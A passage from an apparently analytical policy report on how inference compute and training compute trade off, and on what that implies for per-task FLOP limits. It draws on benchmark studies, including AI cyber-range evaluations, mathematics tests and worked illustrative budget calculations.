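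Unlike a per-task limit, the matching rule used by Snell and colleagues gave the small model extra inference for the training compute it had saved. That saving was spread over all the questions the model would answer in its lifetime, so the heavy-use case, where each question gets the least extra inference, is the closest to a per-task limit. In that case the small model got about 16 times its normal inference and kept its advantage only on the easier questions. Snell and colleagues also reported that choosing a method to suit each question's difficulty could match simple sampling with up to four times less compute, but they did not count the compute needed to estimate the difficulty.

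Later studies found mixed results. In tests by Boizard and colleagues, models usually did best for a given number of FLOP when they answered directly. On open-ended mathematics, however, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned at length scored 55.4%, while a 14-billion-parameter model that answered directly scored 53.6%. If the smaller model's answers were about seven times as long as the larger model's, as was typical for such tasks, it used about 1.5 times as many FLOP.

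Wunderlich and colleagues reran their tests with Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single answer from the 70B version could be better and take less time to run than heavy inference on the 8B one. Their estimate of running time includes the time a chip spends moving parameters out of memory. They cite earlier work which found that FLOP counts make small models with extra inference look better than they are in practice. A FLOP limit would keep that bias, so it may make a small model look like a better choice than its actual running time would suggest.

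By contrast, *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, among models that answer questions about images, small ones gained the most from extra inference. At a fixed compute budget, models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with extra inference often came close to larger models without it and sometimes beat them. Extra inference made results worse on a benchmark that tests only perception, perhaps because a model that has misread an image cannot fix the mistake by thinking for longer.

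### Plateaus and very slow gains

A curve that looks flat may still be rising slowly. Roberts and colleagues model the variation in *p* across tasks with a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts eventually falls as *k*^(−*a*), where a low value of *a* means that many tasks have *p* close to 0. With *a* = 0.1, ten times as many attempts solve only about a fifth of the remaining tasks. A model that solved 50% of the tasks with 1,000 attempts would solve about 60% with 10,000 and 68% with 100,000. The budget it needs to reach 68% is finite, but a hundred times the budget for 50%.

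Evaluators cannot easily distinguish a very low per-attempt success rate *p* from 0. If *p* is 0.0001, an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while someone who makes 23,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator's result therefore supports a claim of safety only at budgets not much larger than the test budget.

Better methods can also raise a plateau. Wu and colleagues designed a search procedure that scores partial solutions and uses more compute on promising ones. With this procedure, Llemma 7B solved 46.8% of the MATH problems at 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP, more than it solved with ordinary sampling at seven times the compute. This total may leave out the scoring model's compute, so the actual reduction is probably smaller. Still, a regulator who estimated this model's plateau from the sampling results would have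 put it too low.

### Where the curves cross

Repeated sampling can make two models' performance curves cross even in a simple case. Suppose a large model uses 30 units of compute per attempt and has a 30% chance of solving any task in a set. A small model uses 1 unit per attempt and has a 5% chance per attempt on 60% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Someone can check every answer.

| Budget per task | Small model | Large model |
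|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 24% | 0% |
| 30 units | 47% | 30% |
| 60 units | 57% | 51% |
| 90 units | 59% | 66% |
| 210 units | 60% | 92% |

The small model is more capable than the large one at budgets up to 60 units, but less capable from 90 units on. At the lowest budget, the large model cannot finish a single answer. A bigger model therefore doesn't always give more capability per FLOP, although it often does on hard problems and at large budgets.

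Which model needs the larger inference budget depends on where the regulator sets the capability of concern. At 50%, the small model needs 35 units and the large one needs 60. At 80%, the large model needs 150 units and the small one never reaches that level. A rule that always gave smaller models a looser limit would therefore be wrong in the 50% case. This matters less if regulators are worried about the hardest capabilities, which are the most likely to lie above a small model's plateau. The experiments so far cannot settle whether the capabilities of concern lie above that plateau, because they mostly tested models well behind the current frontier on mathematics and general knowledge.

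Crossings can also occur between models of the same size. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, using 1,060 competition problems. In two pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models, the trained version did better with few attempts and the base version did better with many. This can happen if training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but less likely to find unusual solutions to others. Two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable crossing. In one of them, the trained version led by 3.7 points on the first attempt and was level with its base model at 128 attempts. The two versions in each pair have the same number of parameters and therefore about the same FLOP per token, so a regulator who grouped models by either measure would treat them as identical.

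## What recent models achieve on the same budget

The experiments so far mostly compared small open models at equal FLOP. Tests of leading commercial models fix the budget in tokens or dollars instead, because outsiders do not know how many operations these models use per token. On most of these tests, newer models score higher than older ones with the same budget, and on some they also gain more from a larger budget. The main exceptions are in medicine and defensive security work.

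### Simulated attacks on networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs some of the largest tests of this kind. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, at several token budgets, on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for an AI agent to attack. One imitates a company's network and has 32 attack steps, and the other imitates an industrial control system and has 7.

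With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 company-network steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount, and it did not level off. The best single run completed 22 steps. Models did much worse on the industrial range, where the most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

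If a tenfold increase in tokens gave GPT-4o the full 59% gain, it would complete about one more step. At one step per tenfold increase, it would need about eight such increases, to a budget of 10^15 tokens, to match the 9.8 steps that Opus 4.6 completed. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds that far, and it probably doesn't. For practical purposes, no token budget would get GPT-4o to that level.

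Later models completed both ranges. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI described it as a step up from earlier frontier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI then received a later version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company range in 3 of 10 attempts.

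With only ten attempts each, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The ranges are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to the network, so the scores do not measure how often an attack on a defended target would succeed. The two checkpoints also pose a problem for regulators, since one product name can cover versions with noticeably different capability curves.

### Larger budgets and longer tasks

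Evaluators usually limit the tokens or turns that an agent may use, which keeps tests cheap and comparable. Until late 2025 these limits rarely affected results much, because many models got stuck early and wasted extra budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, presents evidence that this has changed. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

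Both groups of models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained less. Recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models' ability. AISI did enough runs to show the trend but too few to give precise success rates, and it could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the agent software around it.

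Cost per success, a useful measure that Irregular suggests for such tests, is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again because the extra budget only prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. Someone who can retry freely would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, which may be well below the budget at which a single run does best. A per-task limit that counted each attempt separately might therefore never affect them.

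AISI also summarises its results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. To keep models comparable over the years, its standard measurement allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI acknowledges understates what recent models can do. For example, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

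AISI's *More compute, more capability* recalculated the horizons with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon at the current frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a horizon that seemed to double every five months at 2.5 million tokens would double about every three months at 50 million. A regulator who relied on the smaller budget would underestimate both what the newest models can do and how quickly required budgets fall.

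The researchers also looked for the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens, with wide variation around the trend. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These examples grow faster than the exponent implies. Even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would need only 40 times as many tokens as an hour, which is tens or hundreds of millions. The numbers fit better if the exponent describes human time as a function of tokens. AISI said the full analysis was forthcoming.

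AISI estimates that the company range would take an expert about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. If long tasks have a minimum budget like this for every model, the budgets that strong models need cannot keep falling indefinitely. But the minimum may fall as models become more efficient, and AISI has checked the pattern only for software and hacking tasks.

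### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also included AISI's existing results for hacking challenges and the company range, for a total of twelve models, though no benchmark covered all twelve.

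Every model in the main experiment used the same simple agent program, with earlier text summarised so that long runs could continue. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit many answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, for the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned).

The table shows the largest budget for each benchmark and which models were still improving at that budget. The last column is the average gain between evaluators' usual budget and the largest one, converted here to points per tenfold increase in budget so that the rows are comparable.

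| Benchmark | Largest budget (tokens) | Models still improving | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | All 6 | About 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | Mixed | About 1 point |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | Mostly the newer ones | About 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it | About 6 points |
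| HealthBench (medical answers) | 10 million | None of 6 | About 0.1 points |
| Hacking challenges | 50 million | All 10 | Not given |
| Company range | 100 million | 3 of 5 | Not given |

The conversion matters for TerminalBench because the usual budget was already about 7.3 million tokens, so the test covered only a small increase in tokens. The raw gain was 1.3 points, which McFadyen and colleagues describe as limited. The usual budget is an estimate, since the benchmark limits time rather than tokens.

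A very small gain can also be enough for a curve to count as "still improving". McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase, which is a gain of less than 0.3 points. One extra step in one of a model's five runs is enough to exceed that on the company range, and two late successes among 355 runs are enough on the hacking challenges.

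Two models levelled off on the company range, and McFadyen and colleagues think they did so for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the later ones, as in the invented example, where the weaker model stops improving while the stronger one continues. But the test had only twelve problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

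The HealthBench result shows how much a plateau depends on the way a model spends its budget. Scores barely changed between 16,000 and 10 million tokens when the model used them in a single run. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total across ten shorter runs and counted only the best one, the share of questions above their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same change raised the score from 42% to 61%. Achieving these gains in practice depends on someone being able to recognise the best answer.

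Splitting the budget helped much less on tasks where the agent has to build on its earlier work. On TerminalBench, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro only at 23 to 30 million. Below those totals, each short run ended before it had done enough work. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting, and three of them did better with one long run on FrontierMath.

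Repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and by 9 points when it didn't. The 9-point figure is more realistic because someone with a real exam question would not have that information.

These scores all come from one basic agent program, so McFadyen and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on what the models can do.

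### How far required budgets fall between models

In the same study, McFadyen and colleagues roughly estimated how many fewer output tokens newer models need for the same task. They regressed the logarithm of output tokens on model release date, using only tasks each model could solve. For hacking challenges, the coefficient was −0.599 over the whole period from April 2025 to April 2026, so the newest model needed about 10^−0.599, or a quarter, of the oldest model's output tokens on a challenge of average difficulty. Output tokens fell by about a third on TerminalBench and a fifth on SWE-Bench Pro. There was no reliable difference on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

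These savings are much smaller than the hundredfold gap in the invented example, but they cover only a year of releases and only tasks that a model could solve in at least two attempts. The number of tasks the models could solve changed more. On a hacking challenge of average difficulty, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to succeed in at least two attempts. In these data, the models that could do a task needed modestly different budgets, while many weaker models never succeeded within the largest budget tested. A single limit would still miss some runs by the stronger models, but its most common error would probably be flagging long runs by models that could not do the task.

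For each model, McFadyen and colleagues recorded the token budget at which its success rate first exceeded 5%, a very low level of capability. Newer models tended to exceed 5% with fewer tokens on all five main benchmarks, but the tendency was weak. Assuming no ties, the reported correlations imply that the newer model needed fewer tokens in 10 or 11 of the 15 possible pairs among the six models. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks. Release date is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens a model needs on a particular task.

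### Open mathematics problems at $300 each

Adamczewski and Bloom found a sharper difference between models in *FrontierMath Erdős*, using a test with a dollar limit. They gave five models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. It got one attempt per conjecture, which ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work.

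A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The budgets were not exactly equal. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software charged it at Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Runs that hit the limit had really spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which removed a third solution that had cost $405. But the display Astra saw during the runs overstated its remaining budget, and it might have paced its work differently with the correct figure. At the true prices, a dollar also bought only about half as many tokens for Astra as for Sol, so an equal token budget would have favoured Astra more.

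Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts using only Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

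The cost of solving a single conjecture varies a lot between attempts. Astra solved No. 74 for $47 in one attempt and $271 in another, so a required budget has to be stated with a probability of success. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original run, but produced only two and a half times as many solutions. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after 172 attempts.

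The zero scores of the other four models show only that none was likely to solve many of these problems for $300. A model with a 50% chance on each of the two conjectures that Astra solved would still fail both a quarter of the time. The extra attempts used only Astra, so there is no evidence about what the others would do with $1,000 per problem.

The models also used part of each budget to write the proof in a form that software can check. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an extreme case from an earlier Erdős problem, in which an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean. A model that only had to find the argument might need a much smaller budget.

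By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. OpenAI did not produce these proofs under the benchmark's rules, so they show that more of the problems could be solved, but not what budget a given model needs to solve them.

### Attack and defence at equal cost

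More spending does not help equally on all tasks, even within one field. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, and BOTS v1, where agents search recorded logs to answer 31 scored questions about past security incidents. Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per challenge or question. The researchers also rescored each run for a limit of $0.80, counting it as a failure if it had spent more. The agents did not know their budgets, so they could not have adjusted their work to the lower limit.

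| Model | Cybench, $0.80 | Cybench, full limit | BOTS v1, $0.80 | BOTS v1, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

DeepSeek v4 Pro shows no gain on Cybench because its limit there was only $0.75.

The models rank differently by required budget on the two tests. To reach 70% on Cybench, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash needed less than $0.80, while Opus 4.8 needed between $0.80 and $2.10. To reach 80% on BOTS v1, Opus 4.8 needed less than $0.80 and GPT-5.5 needed more, while neither DeepSeek model reached that score. A regulator who set one budget per model for all security work would get at least one of these cases wrong.

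On BOTS v1, spending more did not reliably raise the score. GPT-5.5 cost about twice as much as Opus 4.8 over the whole test and scored 13 points lower. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the range of chance. They think success depended more on finding the right records than on the amount of reasoning, and that the extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the important clue.

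The curves may be flat for other reasons. BOTS v1 is old and public, and both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored at least 50% from the questions alone, without the logs. A model needs almost no budget for answers it already remembers. Runs also stopped after 250 messages, and 14 of the 93 DeepSeek v4 Flash runs with the $4.20 limit reached that point, so money was not always the constraint.

Safeguards had a larger effect than budget for some models. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench runs and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol scored 87.2% on the same challenges. The later runs may have differed in other ways, and Sol's BOTS v1 score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, so verification may not explain the whole Cybench gain. Still, anyone estimating Sol's capability curve from the earlier runs would have thought it nearly useless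 for hacking at any budget.

### From tokens and dollars to FLOP

None of these tests measured FLOP, which is hard to estimate from their token totals. AISI's totals include everything the agent reads, and an agent rereads much of its earlier text at every call. Suppose it makes 1,000 calls of 100,000 tokens each, and 1,000 of the tokens in each call are new. The total is 100 million tokens, but with a key-value cache the computer processes only about 1 million of them in full. AISI's costs suggest that rereading is a large part of its totals. Its runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60 each, while 50 million output tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about $1,000 at list price.

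Converting tokens to FLOP probably matters little for the largest differences between models. If Opus 4.6 used 100 times as many FLOP per token as GPT-4o, which is an extreme assumption, a comparison at equal FLOP would give GPT-4o a billion tokens on the company range instead of 10 million. By the earlier extrapolation, GPT-4o would then complete about two more steps, for a total of 3.7, while Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

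Smaller differences between models could disappear when measured in FLOP. The newest model needed a quarter of the oldest model's output tokens on hacking challenges, but if it used four times as many FLOP per token, both models would need about the same number of FLOP. Nobody outside the developers can rule this out. Dollar comparisons may track FLOP more closely than token comparisons do, since larger models generally cost more per token, but price is only a loose guide to computation.

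The tests also don't show why newer models do better. McFadyen and colleagues order the models by release date, but successive releases can differ in size, training compute, training data and the amount of reinforcement learning on long tasks, any of which could raise a capability curve. If the gains come mostly from training compute, a regulator could use a model's total training compute to estimate its required budget, but if they come mostly from better training methods, two models trained with the same compute could need very different budgets.

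## Trading training compute against inference compute

A regulator could use training compute to estimate how much inference compute a model needs for a task if extra inference replaced training at a known rate. Researchers have been estimating this rate since 2021. Most find that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 10 to 100 times as much inference to do equally well. But the rate depends heavily on the task, and extra inference can't make up for too large a gap in training compute.

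### Equal-capability curves and the frontier

Suppose a graph has training compute on one axis and per-task inference compute on the other. An equal-capability curve joins all the combinations that give the same performance. If *K* is training compute, *C* is inference compute per task and *P\** is the capability of concern, the curve is the set of points where

*P*(*K*, *C*) = *P\**.

The value of *C* on this curve for a given *K* is the required budget of a model trained with that much compute. The curve is roughly L-shaped. Below some level of training compute it rises without limit, because the model levels off before reaching *P\** and its required budget is infinite. At very high training compute it flattens, because even an excellent model has to write one answer. In between, its slope gives the rate at which one kind of compute replaces the other:

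d*C*/d*K* = −(∂*P*/∂*K*) / (∂*P*/∂*C*).

This rate is the gain from a little more training divided by the gain from a little more inference. Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that the rate stays the same under any rescaling of the score that keeps results in the same order. It is therefore reasonable to compare rates from tests with different scoring systems.

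The capability-per-FLOP frontier is the best performance that any available model *m* reaches at each budget:

*F*(*C*) = the largest *P*(*m*, *C*) over all available models.

The frontier first reaches *P\** at the smallest budget that any model needs to reach it. A single limit set there would miss no dangerous runs, but it would raise false alarms for every model that needs more. It would also need frequent revision. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the dollar cost of reaching a given score on a standard index of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year. Other ways of averaging the same data gave factors of 27 and 32,000, so the speed is very uncertain.

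Emadi defines the frontier more broadly, to include untried ways of using a budget. Test results can give only a lower bound on that frontier, so the smallest sufficient budget may be below the smallest one testers have found.

### The rate in a board game

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training compute trades against inference compute in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one. The networks played each other, and Jones rated them by their results. On a 9×9 board, he then varied how many positions each network examined per move, from 1 to 512.

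Each tenfold increase in training compute let a network reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until the search examined only one position, the minimum possible. Jones had expected compute during play to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He suggested that a search during play has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

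Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended this experiment for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that the tradeoff depended on the level of play. For weak players, ten times the training compute had about the same effect as 40 times the inference compute. For strong players, it matched only about 5 times the inference compute, and at perfect play the tradeoff disappeared.

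Even in one small game, a single exchange rate between training and inference compute was only an approximation. Hex also has exact rules, and perfect play is possible on a small board, so the result is weak evidence of how far one kind of compute could be traded for the other on open-ended tasks.

### Rates for language tasks

Villalobos and Atkinson also looked at language models, mainly using published results on programming and mathematics. They gave different rates for different kinds of task.

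| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or narrow skills | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

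The last row matters most for regulation, because Villalobos and Atkinson named hacking as a possible example, but it is also the least certain. They extrapolated it over twice the range of their data, from results for AlphaCode, a program-writing system that could make very many attempts. They said they had low confidence in the larger figure, and another model's accuracy levelled off on an easier mathematics test. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its answers, the trade was much smaller, with 10 times the training compute exchanged for about 28 times the inference compute.

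Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining methods might extend the trade to a 100- to 1,000-fold saving on tasks whose answers are not easy to check. Combining similar methods, such as two forms of repeated sampling, would gain little over using one. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise says the trade works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

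These estimates leave out chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Villalobos and Atkinson could not measure a trade-off rate for it because they found little data, and in 2023 people mostly either used the technique or didn't, with no way to vary the amount. The gap is serious because reasoning models now rely on this technique, with adjustable budgets.

### Later estimates that rest on the same evidence

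Ord took his range, in which ten times the inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, from Villalobos and Atkinson. The February version of his essay also cites Jones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simpler rate, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. It also attributes this rate to Villalobos and Atkinson, although they report that cutting either kind of compute tenfold usually requires increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold.

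*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy, puts the exchange into a formula:

*K*(effective) = *K* × *x*^(1/*r*).

Here *x* is the inference compute a model uses, as a multiple of its basic inference compute, and *r* (*m* in *GATE*) is the number of tenfold increases in inference that replace one tenfold increase in training. The default value of *r* is 2, and its range is 1 to 4. At the default, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and given 100 times its basic inference compute performs like one trained with 10^31 FLOP.

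*GATE* also caps *x* at 100,000 by default, with a range from 1,000 to 10 million. *GATE* states that no amount of inference can fully replace a sufficiently large training run. Both the rate and the cap come from Villalobos and Atkinson, so agreement between *GATE*, Ord and the 2023 report is not independent confirmation.

In Ord's illustration, 10,000 times the normal inference made a 10^24 FLOP model perform like a 10^27 FLOP one. With *r* = 2, the formula instead gives performance like that of a 10^26 FLOP model. Ord's result needs *r* to be about 1.3, which is within the published range but towards its favourable end.

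*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* represents reasoning as a "directed stochastic skill search", a partly random walk through a network of skills that the model learned in training. The walk can follow one path, as in chain of thought, or branch into several. The paper gives formulas for the chance of success and the compute used in each case. In a simplified version, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute.

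Suppose accuracy also rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If ten times the training compute adds 8 points of accuracy and ten times the inference compute adds 4, it takes two tenfold increases in inference to replace one in training, so *r* is 2. But in the theory, the best reasoning strategy depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability, which is a reason to expect *r* to vary with both. The theory therefore supports the general form of the exchange better than any particular value of *r*.

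### Newer models

Ruiloba Portilla re-estimated the rate in August 2026 from published test results, many of them for reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude and says it agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

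This is a useful check because it includes long reasoning, which the 2023 estimates did not. It leaves out repeated sampling, which they did include. But there are several reasons not to rely on it heavily:

- It counts tokens, and a smaller model usually spends fewer FLOP on each. If cost per token grows with the square root of training compute, as in the example below, the gap in FLOP is only about 4.5 times.
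- The training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and Ruiloba Portilla says the errors are large enough to affect the rate.
- Each group mixes models from different dates, so some of the difference may come from better training methods.

A comparison of two models released together avoids the last problem. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, and the larger model scored higher at every token budget that Ruiloba Portilla examined. It also gained about five times as many points from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The figure of five is less solid than the finding that the larger model scored higher throughout, because a ratio of gains, unlike an exchange rate, depends on how the test is scored. Still, an exchange rate measured on one benchmark would probably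 be wrong for another.

### Three models and their required budgets

An example shows what these rates imply for a per-task limit. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real models.

The reference model is trained with 10^26 FLOP and reaches the capability of concern by generating 1,000 tokens. Two weaker models are trained with 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. Each model uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it generates, and the example ignores the compute used for attention and for reading the prompt.

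All three models are "compute-optimal", meaning that their developers divided the training compute between model size and training text in the way that minimises prediction error. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, because it also involves a backward pass that works out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with *N* parameters,

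*K* = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120 × *N*², so *N* = √(*K* / 120).

The reference model therefore has about 913 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP per token, or 1.8 × 10^15 for its answer. A model trained with a tenth of the compute has about 3.2 (√10) times fewer parameters and uses 3.2 times less compute for an answer of the same length.

It also needs more tokens. If ten times the inference is worth ten times the training, it needs 10 times as many. If ten times the inference is worth only 3 times the training, then *r* = 1 / log10(3), or about 2.1, and it needs about 125 times as many. The required budget is

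*B* = 2 × *N* × 1,000 × (10^26 / *K*)^*r*.

| Training compute | Parameters | FLOP for 1,000 tokens | Extra inference needed | Required budget (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 1.8 × 10^15 | None | 2 × 10^15 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 × 10^14 | 10 to 125 times | 6 × 10^15 to 7 × 10^16 |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 × 10^14 | 100 to 15,500 times | 2 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^18 |

If a model is far enough below the reference model, no amount of inference compute is enough for the task. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP would have about 9 billion parameters and 1/10,000 of the reference model's training compute. A gap that large is at the limit of what Villalobos and Atkinson thought extra inference could make up for on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and well beyond the limit for other tasks.

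The model trained with 10^24 FLOP may also be out of range. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that extra inference could reduce training compute about 10-fold for most language tasks, and this model would need a 100-fold reduction. A finite amount of inference compute would then be enough for step-by-step reasoning or easily checked work, but no amount would be enough for most other tasks.

### A limit of 10^17 FLOP for every model

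Now suppose a law applies a duty to any task that uses more than 10^17 FLOP.

The reference model could write about 55,000 tokens on one problem before the duty applied, enough for 55 separate answers of 1,000 tokens each. It reaches the capability of concern with the first answer, so the limit misses all its dangerous runs between 2 × 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP. Most uses of the model for a task this short probably fall in that range.

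The limit is also too high for the model trained with 10^25 FLOP, although by an uncertain amount. It is 17 times the required budget at the favourable exchange rate but only 1.4 times at the unfavourable one.

For the model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the type of error depends on the rate. At the favourable end, the limit misses runs between 2 × 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP that reach the capability of concern. At the unfavourable end, it flags runs between 10^17 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP that do not reach it. If the model's performance levels off before reaching that capability, all its flagged runs are false alarms.

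If the limit were lowered to 2 × 10^15, the duty would apply to the reference model at about the right point. But it would then apply to the smallest model after about 11,000 tokens, the length of one fairly long piece of reasoning.

### Which assumptions matter most

The exchange rate has the largest effect on the gap between models. It is an exponent, so the uncertainty grows with each tenfold difference in training compute. The range for the 10^25 model covers a factor of about 12, and the range for the 10^24 model covers a factor of about 156. *GATE* allows *r* to be as high as 4. At that value, the 10^25 model's threshold would be about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the 10^24 model would need 100 million times its ordinary inference compute, far beyond *GATE*'s cap.

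The results also depend on the baseline for the extra inference. The example multiplies each model's own ordinary use, which is how Ord states the rate. Villalobos and Atkinson give an AlphaCode example in which cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 30 times as much inference as the larger model uses, or 1,000 times as much as the smaller model normally uses. For the 10^25 model here, the first figure gives a required budget of 6 × 10^16 FLOP and the second gives 6 × 10^17. The 10^17 limit falls between them, so a rule based on an exchange rate would have to specify the baseline.

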